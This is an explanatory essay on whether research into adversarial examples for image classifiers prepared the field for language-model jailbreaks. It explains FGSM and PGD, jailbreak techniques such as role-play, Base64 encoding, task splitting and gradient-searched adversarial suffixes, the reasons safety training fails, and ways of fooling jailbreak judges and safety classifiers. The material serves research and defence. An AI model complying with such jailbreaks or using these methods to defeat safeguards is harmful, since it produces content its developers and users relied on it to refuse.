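# Did research on fooling image classifiers prepare the field for language-model jailbreaks?

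## What adversarial examples and jailbreaks are, and what counts as preparation

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the classic case, the input is a photograph, the model is a classifier (a program that names what the photograph shows), and the change is too slight for a person to notice. A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, produce content its developer trained it to refuse.

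Research on fooling image classifiers took off in 2013 and had produced thousands of papers by the time ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022. Some of these researchers then turned to jailbreaks, bringing their tools and a good deal of pessimism. How much either helped against jailbreaks depends on technical details, starting with how a classifier works.

### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in the CIFAR-10 collection, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. Researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1. The network multiplies them by weights (the numbers that training adjusts), adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and repeats the process through a series of layers. The final layer produces one score for each possible label. The network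 then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and outputs the label with the highest probability.

The loss measures how wrong a network is on a given image. The usual version, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct label. A network that assigns the correct label a probability of 90% has a loss of about 0.1, and one that assigns it 1% has a loss of about 4.6. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number we might change. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases and the others stay fixed. In training, those numbers are the weights, and the software nudges each one in the direction that lowers the loss.

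The same calculation works with the weights fixed and the pixels allowed to change. An attacker computes how the loss responds to each pixel, then changes the pixels to raise it. Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher who has broken many published defences, said "If you can train your model, you can attack your model" in a talk from around 2024, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*.

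### The 2013 discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* for images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. They took an image, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network give that label while keeping every pixel within its legal range. Because this is hard to solve exactly, they had an optimiser minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss measured against the wrong label. The method worked on every network and image they tried. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled a row of unrelated pictures "ostrich", although the altered pictures looked the same as the originals.

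Szegedy and colleagues found that a tiny change to a picture could change the label a network gave it. This was surprising because tiny random changes mostly leave the label alone, and it had seemed safe to assume that other tiny changes would too. On handwritten digits, a distortion of about 0.06 per pixel brought accuracy down to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, some sixteen times larger, made the digits barely legible to people, yet the network still got 51% of them right. Random noise almost never hits the directions that cause these failures, but a search that uses the network's gradient finds them quickly.

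They also saw attack transfer, meaning that an attack made on one model works on another. Digits altered to fool a network with two layers of 200 units also fooled a smaller network 20.3% of the time. Random noise about one and a half times the size of those alterations never fooled the smaller network, and noise more than four times their size fooled it 5% of the time. Between other pairs of networks, the rate ranged from 2% to 87%. Attack transfer lets an attacker who cannot see inside the target build the attack on a substitute.

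Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (first published in 2013, reposted in 2017), came to the same idea from computer security. Their example was a program that sorts PDF files into legitimate and malicious, and an attacker who wants a malicious file to pass. They first specified what the attacker wants, knows and can change, which researchers now call a threat model. They considered two settings that are now standard. In one, the attacker has the trained classifier, which is now called white-box access. In the other, the attacker lacks the model and trains a substitute on similar data, using the target's answers where those are available. This is one form of black-box attack, in which the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs.

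Biggio and colleagues' algorithm starts from the malicious sample and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the classifier's "malicious" score. If a step takes the sample beyond a fixed maximum distance from the original, the algorithm pulls it back to the edge of the allowed region. The researchers also added realistic limits, since an attacker who edits a PDF can add content but cannot easily remove it. Whereas Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong answer, Biggio and colleagues limited the size of the change and lowered the score as far as possible, reasoning that a defender can catch a sample that barely slips through by shifting the threshold a little. Image research later settled on this second formulation.

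Papers disagree slightly over who deserves credit for discovering adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) names Szegedy and colleagues as the first to observe them, while *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) credits Biggio's group with anticipating the discovery and traces attacks on spam filters back to 2004.

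### One step, then many

The optimiser of 2013 was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, L the loss, and ∇ₓ L the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel value moves by the full amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. The perturbation bound ε is the most an attacker may change each pixel value. In image studies it is usually 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

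A toy example shows why such a small bound is enough. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 3,072 pixel values by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" otherwise. Every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. The attacker lowers each pixel value that has a positive weight and raises each one that has a negative weight, always by 8/255. Each change lowers the total by only about 0.0003, but together they lower it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. A picture that scored 0.5 and was labeled "cat" now scores −0.46 and is labeled "dog". If the attacker had raised or lowered each pixel value at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and the typical shift would have been about 0.017, roughly 55 times smaller.

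Goodfellow and colleagues showed that if each pixel can change by at most ε, the score of a linear classifier with n inputs and weights of average size m can move by ε × m × n. The possible change in score therefore grows with the size of the image, even though the limit per pixel stays the same. They argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because they are too close to linear, and the success of their one-step attack is evidence for this. They tested it on handwritten digits with ε at 0.25, which alters the images a lot but leaves the digits readable. A simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong. A more elaborate network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes.

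Later measurements on real networks count against the explanation, though they don't show that the attack fails. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the altered image generally fell outside the region around the original in which the network behaves linearly, and that the network was more non-linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. So the arithmetic above is exact for a linear score but only a rough guide to a deep network.

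If the loss surface bends, it makes sense to take small steps and look again after each one. That is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard image attack:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the projection Π returns any pixel value that has moved more than ε from its original value to that limit. For example, if a pixel starts at 100 on the 0–255 scale, with ε = 8 and α = 2, and the slope stays positive, the pixel goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. A fifth step would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. If the slope changes sign along the way, later steps move the pixel in the other direction, which can't happen in the one-step attack.

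Mądry and colleagues started PGD from as many as 100,000 random points around a single image and found that the final losses were close together. From this they conjectured, without proof, that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they allowed that isolated points with higher loss might exist. The conjecture still gave the field a common measure, robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that a classifier still gets right under attack. This measure is reliable only if the attack is strong, because a weak attack makes any classifier look robust.

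### Language models and jailbreaks

A language model takes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list of perhaps a hundred thousand. For each token, the model stores an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. From the embeddings on, the arithmetic resembles that of the image classifier. The model outputs the probability that each token on the list comes next in the text; the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Unlike a pixel, a token can't be changed slightly, only replaced with another token.

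A language model trained only on internet text will continue any text it is given, harmful or not. Developers change this in two steps, which Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) describe in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* They first train the model further on instructions paired with good answers. Then they use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's outputs and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Refusal training is the part of this process that teaches the model to turn down harmful requests.

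OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within days users were posting prompts that got around its refusals, which they could write without using gradients. Carlini and colleagues recall early users who told ChatGPT that they were researchers studying harmful language and asked it for test cases of what a model should not write. Kumari, in *Explained* (November 2026), lists forms that are still in use: asking the model to play a character without the usual restrictions, hiding the request in odd spelling or another language, and leading up to it through a series of innocent questions. In prompt injection, the attacker is instead a third party who plants instructions in an email or other material that the model reads for an honest user.

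Attackers find other jailbreaks with search algorithms. An adversarial suffix, for example, is a string found this way, often gibberish to a human reader, that the attacker adds to a request so that the model complies. Some jailbreaks work for only one request on one day, but a universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, and it worries developers far more. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, has released a first framework for grading jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards. According to Kumari, it scores what a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easily people can use the method and how easily others could find it.

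The usual measure of attacks on language models is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour. Many developers now supplement refusal training with a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens the language model's inputs or outputs.

### How large the image literature is

At the end of his talk, Carlini told an audience of alignment researchers that his field had written "over nine thousand papers in ten years" and made very limited progress on one small problem. The figure very probably comes from his public list of adversarial-example papers, which was never confined to images. Carlini (2018) described that list as unfiltered, with more than 1,000 papers, on a reading list he last updated in November 2019. It had reached 13,697 papers when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, which announced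 that a research group there was continuing the list.

The continuation had added 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026. A text classifier trained on Carlini's original entries selects them, and its selections for August 2026 include papers on malware detectors, speech models and jailbreaks of language models. So nine thousand is a fair measure of work on all kinds of adversarial examples up to about 2024, but an overcount for images. The later totals also include some of the jailbreak research that the image work is supposed to have prepared the field for.

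The number of papers measures effort, but the particular problem studied had little practical importance. Carlini's example is a photograph of a cat that a classifier labels "guacamole" after an invisible change, and he told his audience that this was not a real threat. People studied it for other reasons, and Carlini and colleagues give two in their 2023 paper. Some systems, such as content filters and malware detectors, face real attackers, and attacking a system is a good way to find out how badly it can behave. Work done for either reason could be useful beyond this example.

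### What could have carried over

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the image field had simple threat models, automated attacks that outperformed human attackers, somewhat principled defences, and strong tests. Five things could have carried over from this work to jailbreaks: attack methods, training methods, guarantees, testing practice, and a warning about how hard the problem is.

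Attack methods are the easiest to trace. If a jailbreak algorithm computes gradients of a loss with respect to its input and improves the input step by step, it derives from the work of 2013 to 2017, and its inventors usually cite that work. But this is weak evidence of preparation unless the algorithm also finds jailbreaks that people miss, finds them with less effort, or exposes a weakness early enough for developers to act on it. If people writing prompts by hand do as well or better, the earlier work influenced the algorithm but was of little use.

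Among training methods, the candidate for preparation is adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacks generated against it while it trains. Mądry and colleagues described this as a contest between an attacker who raises the loss and a trainer who lowers it. To count as preparation, the method would have to produce language models that withstand attacks absent from their training and still answer ordinary questions properly. We would also need evidence that the method came from the image research. Developers who collect recent jailbreaks and train a model to refuse them are doing something similar, and they could have thought of it without that research.

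A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated bound can succeed. For images, the bound is typically a limit on how much the pixel values may change. To count as preparation for jailbreaks, this work would have to lead to a proof about a language model or its safeguards that covers the kinds of inputs real attackers send. If attackers would not limit themselves to the inputs a proof covers, the mathematics has carried over but the proof protects nobody.

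Testing practice means mainly the adaptive attack, an attack designed against the particular defence under test. Image researchers learned to demand it after many defences that had looked strong against standard attacks fell to custom ones. If this practice carried over to jailbreak research, evaluators would attack a safeguard with full knowledge of how it works and catch weaknesses that a fixed set of old prompts would miss. If papers on jailbreak defences instead repeat the mistakes of the image papers, that would be evidence that the lesson was available but researchers did not apply it.

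It is harder to tell whether the warning prepared anyone, because a warning can be correct and change nothing. Carlini told an audience of alignment researchers that their problem was harder than his and that they perhaps had less time. He said they should choose it so that they could succeed without first solving adversarial examples. To show that the image work prepared anyone in this way, we need evidence that it affected their decisions. Strong evidence would be a developer who expected from the start that attackers would break the model, put other barriers around it, and cited the image research as a reason. Building the same barriers only after users had broken the model in public would be weaker evidence.

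For all five, the right comparison is with a field that had never done the image research when ChatGPT came out in 2022. That field would still have had gradients, since every neural network learns by them, as well as older security work on spam filters and many users posting jailbreaks for fun. The image research therefore doesn't deserve credit for everything that resembles it. But the fact that jailbreaks still work doesn't show that it was wasted. If the field would have reinvented an idea within a few months, already having it saved only those few months. An idea that took image researchers years of embarrassing mistakes to learn may have helped much more. The image research could also have set the field back, if habits formed on images led people to work on the wrong problem.

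The fact that some researchers worked in both fields doesn't settle the question either. Ludwig Schmidt co-wrote both the 2017 paper on PGD and the 2023 paper on attacking aligned chat models, and Carlini worked on image defences for years before he worked on language models. Their careers show how ideas could have travelled from one field to the other. But able people would have taken up jailbreaks anyway, and those without a background in image research would have brought other ideas.

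## Whether a jailbreak is an adversarial example

Researchers who moved from images to chat models often treat jailbreaks and adversarial images as the same problem. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), for example, classes universal jailbreaks as a particularly potent kind of adversarial example. The argument for this view has four premises. First, the network's weights are fixed, and someone other than the developer chooses the input. Second, that person looks for the worst input, while ordinary testing uses typical ones. Third, the resulting output is an error. Fourth, the error happens because training shaped the network's behaviour on the inputs it covered and guarantees nothing about the rest. If all four are true of jailbreaks, we should be able to learn a lot about them from a decade of results on images.

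Four kinds of attack show where the premises hold: an adversarial suffix, a role-play request, a harmful task split into innocent-looking questions whose answers the attacker combines, and, for models that also read images, a picture whose pixels a search program has altered. An outsider chooses the input in all four, so the dispute is about the other premises.

### The worst input, within what limits?

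Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write the attacker's problem as a maximum:

δ*(x) = max d( f(x), f(x̃) ), over all x̃ in C(x)

Here f is the model, x the original input, C(x) the set of inputs the attacker may use in its place, and d the distance between two outputs. The suffix and the altered picture fit this formula well, because in both cases a program tries to maximize a number. Role-play fits more loosely. A person tries different wordings and keeps whichever one works, which is still a search, though a slow one. The split task doesn't fit, because each input the model receives is ordinary. We could count the whole series as a single input, but if the attacker puts each question to a different model, no model receives the whole series.

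The set C(x) is harder to apply to jailbreaks. In image research it is the perturbation bound, which keeps the correct answer known. If no pixel of a cat photograph moves by more than 8/255, the result is still a photograph of a cat, and a program can mark "dog" as wrong without a person checking. Without a bound, the attacker could swap the cat for a dog, and "dog" would be the right answer. Rando and colleagues point out that jailbreaks don't need a bound for this purpose, because the output is forbidden whatever the input was. The attacker may therefore rewrite the request completely, and researchers have found no meaningful limit to replace the pixel bound.

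Some image researchers had already complained that the bound matched no real attacker. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sorted attackers by which inputs they may submit. The strictest category allows only changes that nobody can detect. Looser ones allow any change that keeps the content, any input that looks genuine, or any input that carries a particular payload, as spam must carry its advertisement. The loosest allows any input at all. They found more than fifty defence papers that used roughly the strictest category, but no convincing real attack that required it. The favourite example was a stop sign with subtle markings that fool a self-driving car, but an attacker could get the same result by knocking the sign over.

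People who jailbreak a chatbot for themselves belong in the loosest category because they don't need to hide the input from anyone. Even the altered picture can look like static, unless the attacker is a third party who wants an honest user to pass it on.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which a classifier had to answer "bird" or "bicycle", or decline to answer. Attackers could inspect the model and submit any picture. They won if a panel of people agreed unanimously that the picture showed one of the two and the model confidently named the other. To stop models from declining every picture, the rules required correct answers on 80% of a set of clean ones. The first defence to survive 90 days would take the main prize. This contest is much closer to jailbreaking than the standard image problem was, because attackers could submit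 any picture, people judged the results and the model could refuse to answer.

Image researchers had found something like the language-model problem four years before ChatGPT, but most of them kept working on attacks with a bound on how much the image could change. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes unbounded attacks as relatively under-explored, and notes that without a bound it is hard to compare attacks fairly and unclear how to define a provable defence.

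### Whether the output is an error

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) distinguishes jailbreaks, which elicit unsafe capabilities, from adversarial examples, which cause mistakes. A classifier that labels a cat "guacamole" is wrong about the picture, but a chatbot that stays in character and answers a harmful question may be giving accurate information to someone who asked for it. The paper adds that a single jailbreak often works for many requests, and that people can usually read it and see what it is doing. The gibberish suffix is an exception to the last point.

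Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example broadly, as any input that an attacker designed to make the model err. The suffix, the role-play request and the altered picture all fit this definition if breaking the developer's policy counts as an error. But the correct answer then depends on that policy, and policies differ between developers and change over time. Schwinn and colleagues give the example of benchmarks that count it as a successful jailbreak when a model reproduces copyrighted text, although some developers never trained their models to avoid this.

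The split task does not meet even the broad definition of an adversarial example. Every question is acceptable and every answer is correct, and the harm comes from what the person later does with the answers. Developers have good reason to worry about it, but a more robust network would not stop it.

### Two causes of jailbreaks, and their counterparts in images

Wei and colleagues also propose an explanation for why safety training fails. They tested 30 jailbreak methods on models from spring 2023, using 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of their own systems, and labelled the answers by hand.

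*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* identifies competing objectives as one cause. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets these aims against each other. One attack told the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. Training favours following this instruction because it is harmless in itself, but a refusal would be very unlikely to follow such a phrase in ordinary text. GPT-4 complied with about seven of the 32 requests under this attack, about two when the required opening was just "Hello!", and one with no attack. These are small numbers, but a similar test gave a clearer result. When the prompt included rules against the usual phrases of refusal, the model answered a quarter of the requests, and when those rules were reversed, it answered none. Role-play works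 in much the same way, through detailed instructions about how the character behaves.

The other cause is mismatched generalization. A model learns its abilities from a much wider range of text than its safety training covers, so it can understand some requests that it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues wrote requests in Base64, a standard encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 could read them and complied 34% of the time, while GPT-3.5 usually couldn't and complied 3% of the time. The more capable model was easier to attack in this way, and the researchers concluded that larger models and more data would not solve the problem by themselves.

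These causes remain a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the explanation prominent but says researchers still don't understand well enough why safeguards fail under particular attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports evidence for mismatched generalization from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist individually. The meaningless suffix probably works through both causes, since the search usually aims to make the model begin its reply agreeably and the resulting string is unlike anything in the safety training. The split task works without either cause, because the model has no reason to refuse.

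Mismatched generalization has a fairly close counterpart in images. Gilmer and colleagues took the best defended classifier of handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its limit on pixel changes, and changed only the background around each digit, with no limit on how much. Its accuracy under this attack fell to zero. They also drew a line across the image at a random place and angle, and typically needed only six tries to cause an error. The classifier had learned to resist only the kind of change it met in training. Wei and colleagues saw much the same in Anthropic's Claude v1.3. It refused every role-play attack and even a harmless request in the same role-play format, which suggests that Anthropic had trained it against such attacks. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests they tested, at least one other attack succeeded.

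The standard explanation of the original image failures is different, though. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes them to patterns in the data that do predict the label but are brittle and mean nothing to people. On this account, the classifier failed because it learned something true that its users did not expect, not because it lacked training on some type of picture. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that other adversarial examples use no such patterns and instead exploit weaknesses in one set of weights. We therefore shouldn't expect a single account of the image failures to explain jailbreaks.

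Competing objectives has no good counterpart in image classification. An image classifier is trained for one task, so a picture can't bring that task into conflict with another. The closest parallel is that many defences make a classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures, the conflict named in the title of *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). But the developer settles that trade-off once, in training, whereas a jailbreaker can use each new prompt to set a language model's objectives against each other.

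### Harder to define, to solve and to evaluate

Rando and colleagues argue that these differences make the language-model problem worse than the image one in three ways. One is that the problem is harder to define, because "harmful" has no formal meaning and nearly any input might count as an attack. In their example, a user supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. The model produces forbidden content, but nobody learns anything new.

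Finding a jailbreak automatically is harder than finding an adversarial image, because an attacker can't change tokens by tiny amounts, as with pixels, and no loss function measures harm. Search programs therefore maximise a stand-in, such as the probability that the answer starts with agreement. In 2025 Rando and colleagues judged this search to be close to random and found that people produced the strongest attacks. Schwinn and colleagues add that researchers lost a useful check. An attacker who can change an image without limit should always succeed, so if a defence survives such an attack, the test is faulty. Unlimited automated attacks on language models often failed where people succeeded, so a failed attack might mean either a strong defence or a weak search.

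Jailbreaks are harder to evaluate than attacks on image classifiers because each answer has to be judged harmful or not, whereas in an image study a program compares two labels. Early jailbreak studies looked for stock refusal phrases, and later ones mostly used another language model as the judge. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 100 pairs of prompts and responses, in which three experts agreed 95% of the time and the best judge, GPT-4, matched their majority on 88% of the pairs.

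Judges do much worse under attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit from Schwinn's group, compared four judge models with human labels on responses from several attacks. In a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, accuracy was often close to 50%. One widely used judge correctly scored 45% of one model's responses to plain harmful requests and 58% of another's. The sample was hard because the auditors labelled only responses that a fifth judge had flagged as harmful, which left out plain refusals that are easy to score. The "coin flip" therefore applies to flagged responses rather than to all responses. But published success rates count flagged responses, so errors among them matter a great deal.

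These errors also inflate the success rates of some attacks more than others. Best-of-N, an attack that sends thousands of slightly varied copies of a request, counts as successful if the judge flags any response. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand, 10,000 independent tries will produce about ten false alarms, and the attack will almost certainly count as a success even if the model never gave a harmful answer. In one comparison in the audit, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the auditors corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. The correction multiplies the success rate by the share of flags that are right, so it may understate the success of attacks that collect many flags per request.

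Attackers can also target the judge. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found that three language models used as judges caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses, so the same responses could make an attack look weak or strong depending on the judge. Putting harmless framing around a harmful text changed these judges' verdicts between 57% and 100% of the time. A purpose-built classifier resisted the framing, but a search for adversarial suffixes that used its weights reversed 21 of 30 correct verdicts. These attacks are adversarial examples in almost the original sense, because each text has a correct label and the attacker leaves the harmful part intact.

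### Is the new problem easier, or at least the right one?

One objection that Rando and colleagues consider is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than attacks on image classifiers, because a classifier has to get every picture right, while a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. They answer that the same knowledge can come out in many forms, including the answers to a series of innocent questions, so it is hard even to state what the model must never say. They also doubt defences that look inside the network for signs of a forbidden answer, because attackers got past similar detectors in image research.

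In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) avoided the difficulty of defining unsafe output by counting an output as unsafe if and only if it contained the word "purple". They tried two methods of training three small models not to write the word. After the better one, all three models avoided it on every ordinary test question, including one about mixing red and blue. When a suffix found by search was added to the questions, they avoided it at most 3.5% of the time. Training alone therefore failed to enforce a ban on a single word in every context, although a filter that blocks any output containing "purple" does so trivially.

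The reply therefore holds for a system that checks its outputs against an exact rule, but not for a model that has to avoid forbidden outputs on its own. Real harms aren't defined by exact rules. *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024) reports an attempt to forbid only help with making a bomb. Safety training, adversarial training and existing classifiers each had at least one weakness. The researchers' own classifier did better on many counts, but attackers could break it too.

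Another reply is that the field has finally taken on the right problem. On this view, everyone knew the pixel bound was a toy problem, and real security means facing attackers without such limits. Rando and colleagues agree in part. They think demonstrating attacks on real systems is worthwhile when the potential harm is clear, even if nobody can measure it exactly. For scientific understanding, they want narrow, formal problems like the pixel bound, because researchers can compare results on them. If the field can't solve those, they see little hope of solving vaguer ones.

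Schwinn and colleagues propose testing whether an attack makes a model use slurs, which a program can detect without a judge. They also suggest training a model to keep a key secret unless it receives one particular input, then seeing whether an attack can extract the key. Because the researchers planted that input, they know a successful attack exists, so an attack that fails is weak. This restores the check that image researchers had. In Schwinn and colleagues' 2026 audit, judges' average accuracy rose to just 70% on the 41 behaviours they found easiest to score, which suggests that choosing easier harms does not remove the need for a test without a judge.

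This advice goes against Gilmer and colleagues' complaint. They wrote that Goodfellow and his co-authors had meant the pixel bound as an easily scored toy problem and hoped that solutions to it would generalize, but that the solutions did not seem to. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge the danger, noting that image defences that did well within the bound failed against changes of colour or weather, and that people, not automated attacks, discovered some of the simplest rewordings that defeat chatbots. The hidden key looks like a good way to measure search algorithms, but a defence that protects it may still be useless against a polite request.

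### Which kinds of preparation the differences threaten

The missing bound is the biggest problem for certified defences, because a proof must apply to a defined set of inputs. It also weakens adversarial training. An image trainer can generate something close to the worst allowed attack at every step, whereas a language-model trainer can only use attacks that people or programs have found. Gradient search is also much less effective on text than on pictures, where the inputs are still numbers. However, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* that pictures made by earlier methods tend to fit one model too closely to work on others.

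Adaptive attacks require only knowledge of the defence, not a limit on how much the input changes or access to a gradient. Kim and colleagues used this knowledge to get past their own defence. The method can also be used on language models, but each test takes more resources and is harder to score. Lessons from image classifiers apply most directly to safeguard classifiers, which also sort inputs into fixed categories.

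The warning applies as long as jailbreaks are at least as hard a problem as adversarial images, even if the two problems differ. The one difference that clearly helps the defender is that a chatbot's output can be judged by reading it. Schwinn and colleagues count this as a new opportunity, because a second model can read an answer and block it before the user sees it. The same check wouldn't work on an image classifier, because the label "dog" looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

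## Gradient-based attacks, from pixels to words

PGD works on a picture because the attacker can compute how the loss changes with each pixel value and then adjust each value slightly. An attacker who has a language model's weights can also compute a gradient for every number in every embedding, but a chat window accepts only text, so the attacker can't move "tea" slightly toward "coffee".

### Why the slope is only a guess about a word

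Attackers of language models usually choose a target output and lower the loss measured against it, much as Szegedy and colleagues did with a wrong label chosen in advance. Suppose the loss is L(z) = (z − 1)², where z is a single number. At z = 0 the loss is 1 and the slope is −2. If z is a pixel value and the attacker raises it by 0.03, roughly the usual perturbation bound, the slope gives a predicted drop in loss of 0.06, which is very close to the actual drop of 0.0591.

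Now suppose z belongs to a word's embedding, and the only other word available has z = 3. Switching to that word raises the loss from 1 to 4, but the slope predicts a fall of 6, which is impossible because this loss can't go below zero.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, so the estimate may be fairly accurate for one word and badly wrong for another, and the attacker can't tell which without running the model. Running it on every possible swap takes too much computation, since a list of 100,000 tokens and 20 positions to fill gives two million single swaps to try at every step. Attackers therefore had to decide how far to trust the gradient and how many swaps to check on the model.

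### From letters to triggers

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, trusted it almost completely. Their target was a classifier that read news stories letter by letter and sorted them into four topics. They represented each letter as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the place that stands for that letter. Swapping one letter for another then means removing the 1 from one place and putting it in another, so the estimated change in the loss is:

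(slope at the new letter's place) − (slope at the old letter's place)

One forward and one backward pass through the network give all the slopes needed to rank every possible swap at every position. To combine several swaps, the researchers kept the ten most promising versions of the text at each stage and extended each one.

The attack was allowed to change up to 10% of the letters. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the stories, even counting only mistakes the classifier made with at least 90% confidence. People sorted the altered stories almost as well as the originals, with a median accuracy of 85.7% against 87.5%.

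Words were much harder to attack, and the gradient was only part of the reason. Ebrahimi and colleagues kept the image researchers' rule that an alteration must not change the correct answer. Changing "good" to "bad" in a film review does change it, so they allowed a swap only if the two words had similar embeddings and were the same part of speech, and they left common function words alone. These restrictions excluded nearly every attack, leaving 41 successful examples with one or two swaps, or 2% of the reviews the classifier had got right.

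In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) left the original text unchanged and put a few words in front of it, aiming for words that would work on any text. The idea came from image research, where one fixed perturbation can fool a classifier on many pictures. They could not apply the image attacks directly, so they used HotFlip's estimate, averaged the gradient over a batch of texts, and picked the replacement words with the lowest estimated loss for the whole batch. For each position, they also measured the actual loss of a few top candidates. They tried PGD on the embeddings too, but it took longer to converge.

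Wallace and colleagues cut a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% by putting three unrelated words in front of them. Another model judged whether one sentence followed from another, and adding the word "nobody" made it label 99.4% of the sentences that did follow as contradictions. They also attacked GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. A short trigger made it write racist text whatever the user wrote next, and a trigger built on the version with 117 million weights also worked on one with 345 million.

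So an automatic, universal attack on a text generator existed three years before ChatGPT, and it also transferred between models. It wasn't a jailbreak, because GPT-2 had no refusal training to get around. But the work gave readers in 2019 good reason to expect that gradients could also find inputs that defeat refusal training.

### Search tools for studying models

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) took the next step in *AutoPrompt*, to study what a language model had learned, not to attack it. Their results depended heavily on how they phrased the question, so they used a search to choose the phrasing. For each position, they used the gradient to shortlist 10 to 100 words, then ran the model on each and kept the best, so the gradient alone no longer determined the choice.

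One model classified film reviews correctly 91.4% of the time with prompts this search found, against 85.2% with a prompt the researchers wrote by hand. The best prompts were mostly gibberish. Wallace co-wrote the paper, so the attack work fed directly into this tool.

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) improved the shortlist in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*. Their algorithm, ARCA, searches for a prompt and an output together, such as a French prompt that the model continues in English. Earlier methods measured the slope only at the current word, while ARCA averages the slopes at several randomly chosen words. Jones and colleagues conjectured that this helps because estimates from a slope "degrade with distance", so an average over scattered points should describe the whole list of words better. Averaging beat the single measurement in their tests.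 Prompts that made GPT-2 fail also often caused similar failures in GPT-3, a much larger model.

### The test of June 2023

None of these methods had been tested on a chat model trained to behave well until Carlini and colleagues did so in the first half of 2023. They let the attacker add up to 30 tokens to a user's message, and counted an attack as successful if the reply contained a chosen toxic phrase of one to three tokens. Chat software inserts a marker between the user's message and the model's reply, so the attacker doesn't control the text immediately before the reply. Jones and colleagues had assumed the attacker did, and the attack is much harder without that control.

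They tried ARCA and an older method, GBDA, which assigns probabilities to all tokens instead of choosing one, then adjusts those probabilities by gradient. On GPT-2, ARCA succeeded 67% of the time when its tokens came before the user's question and 84% when they came after. On Vicuna, an open chat model trained partly on ChatGPT's answers, the success rates for the same two placements were 6% and 8% for ARCA, and 0% and 1% for GBDA.

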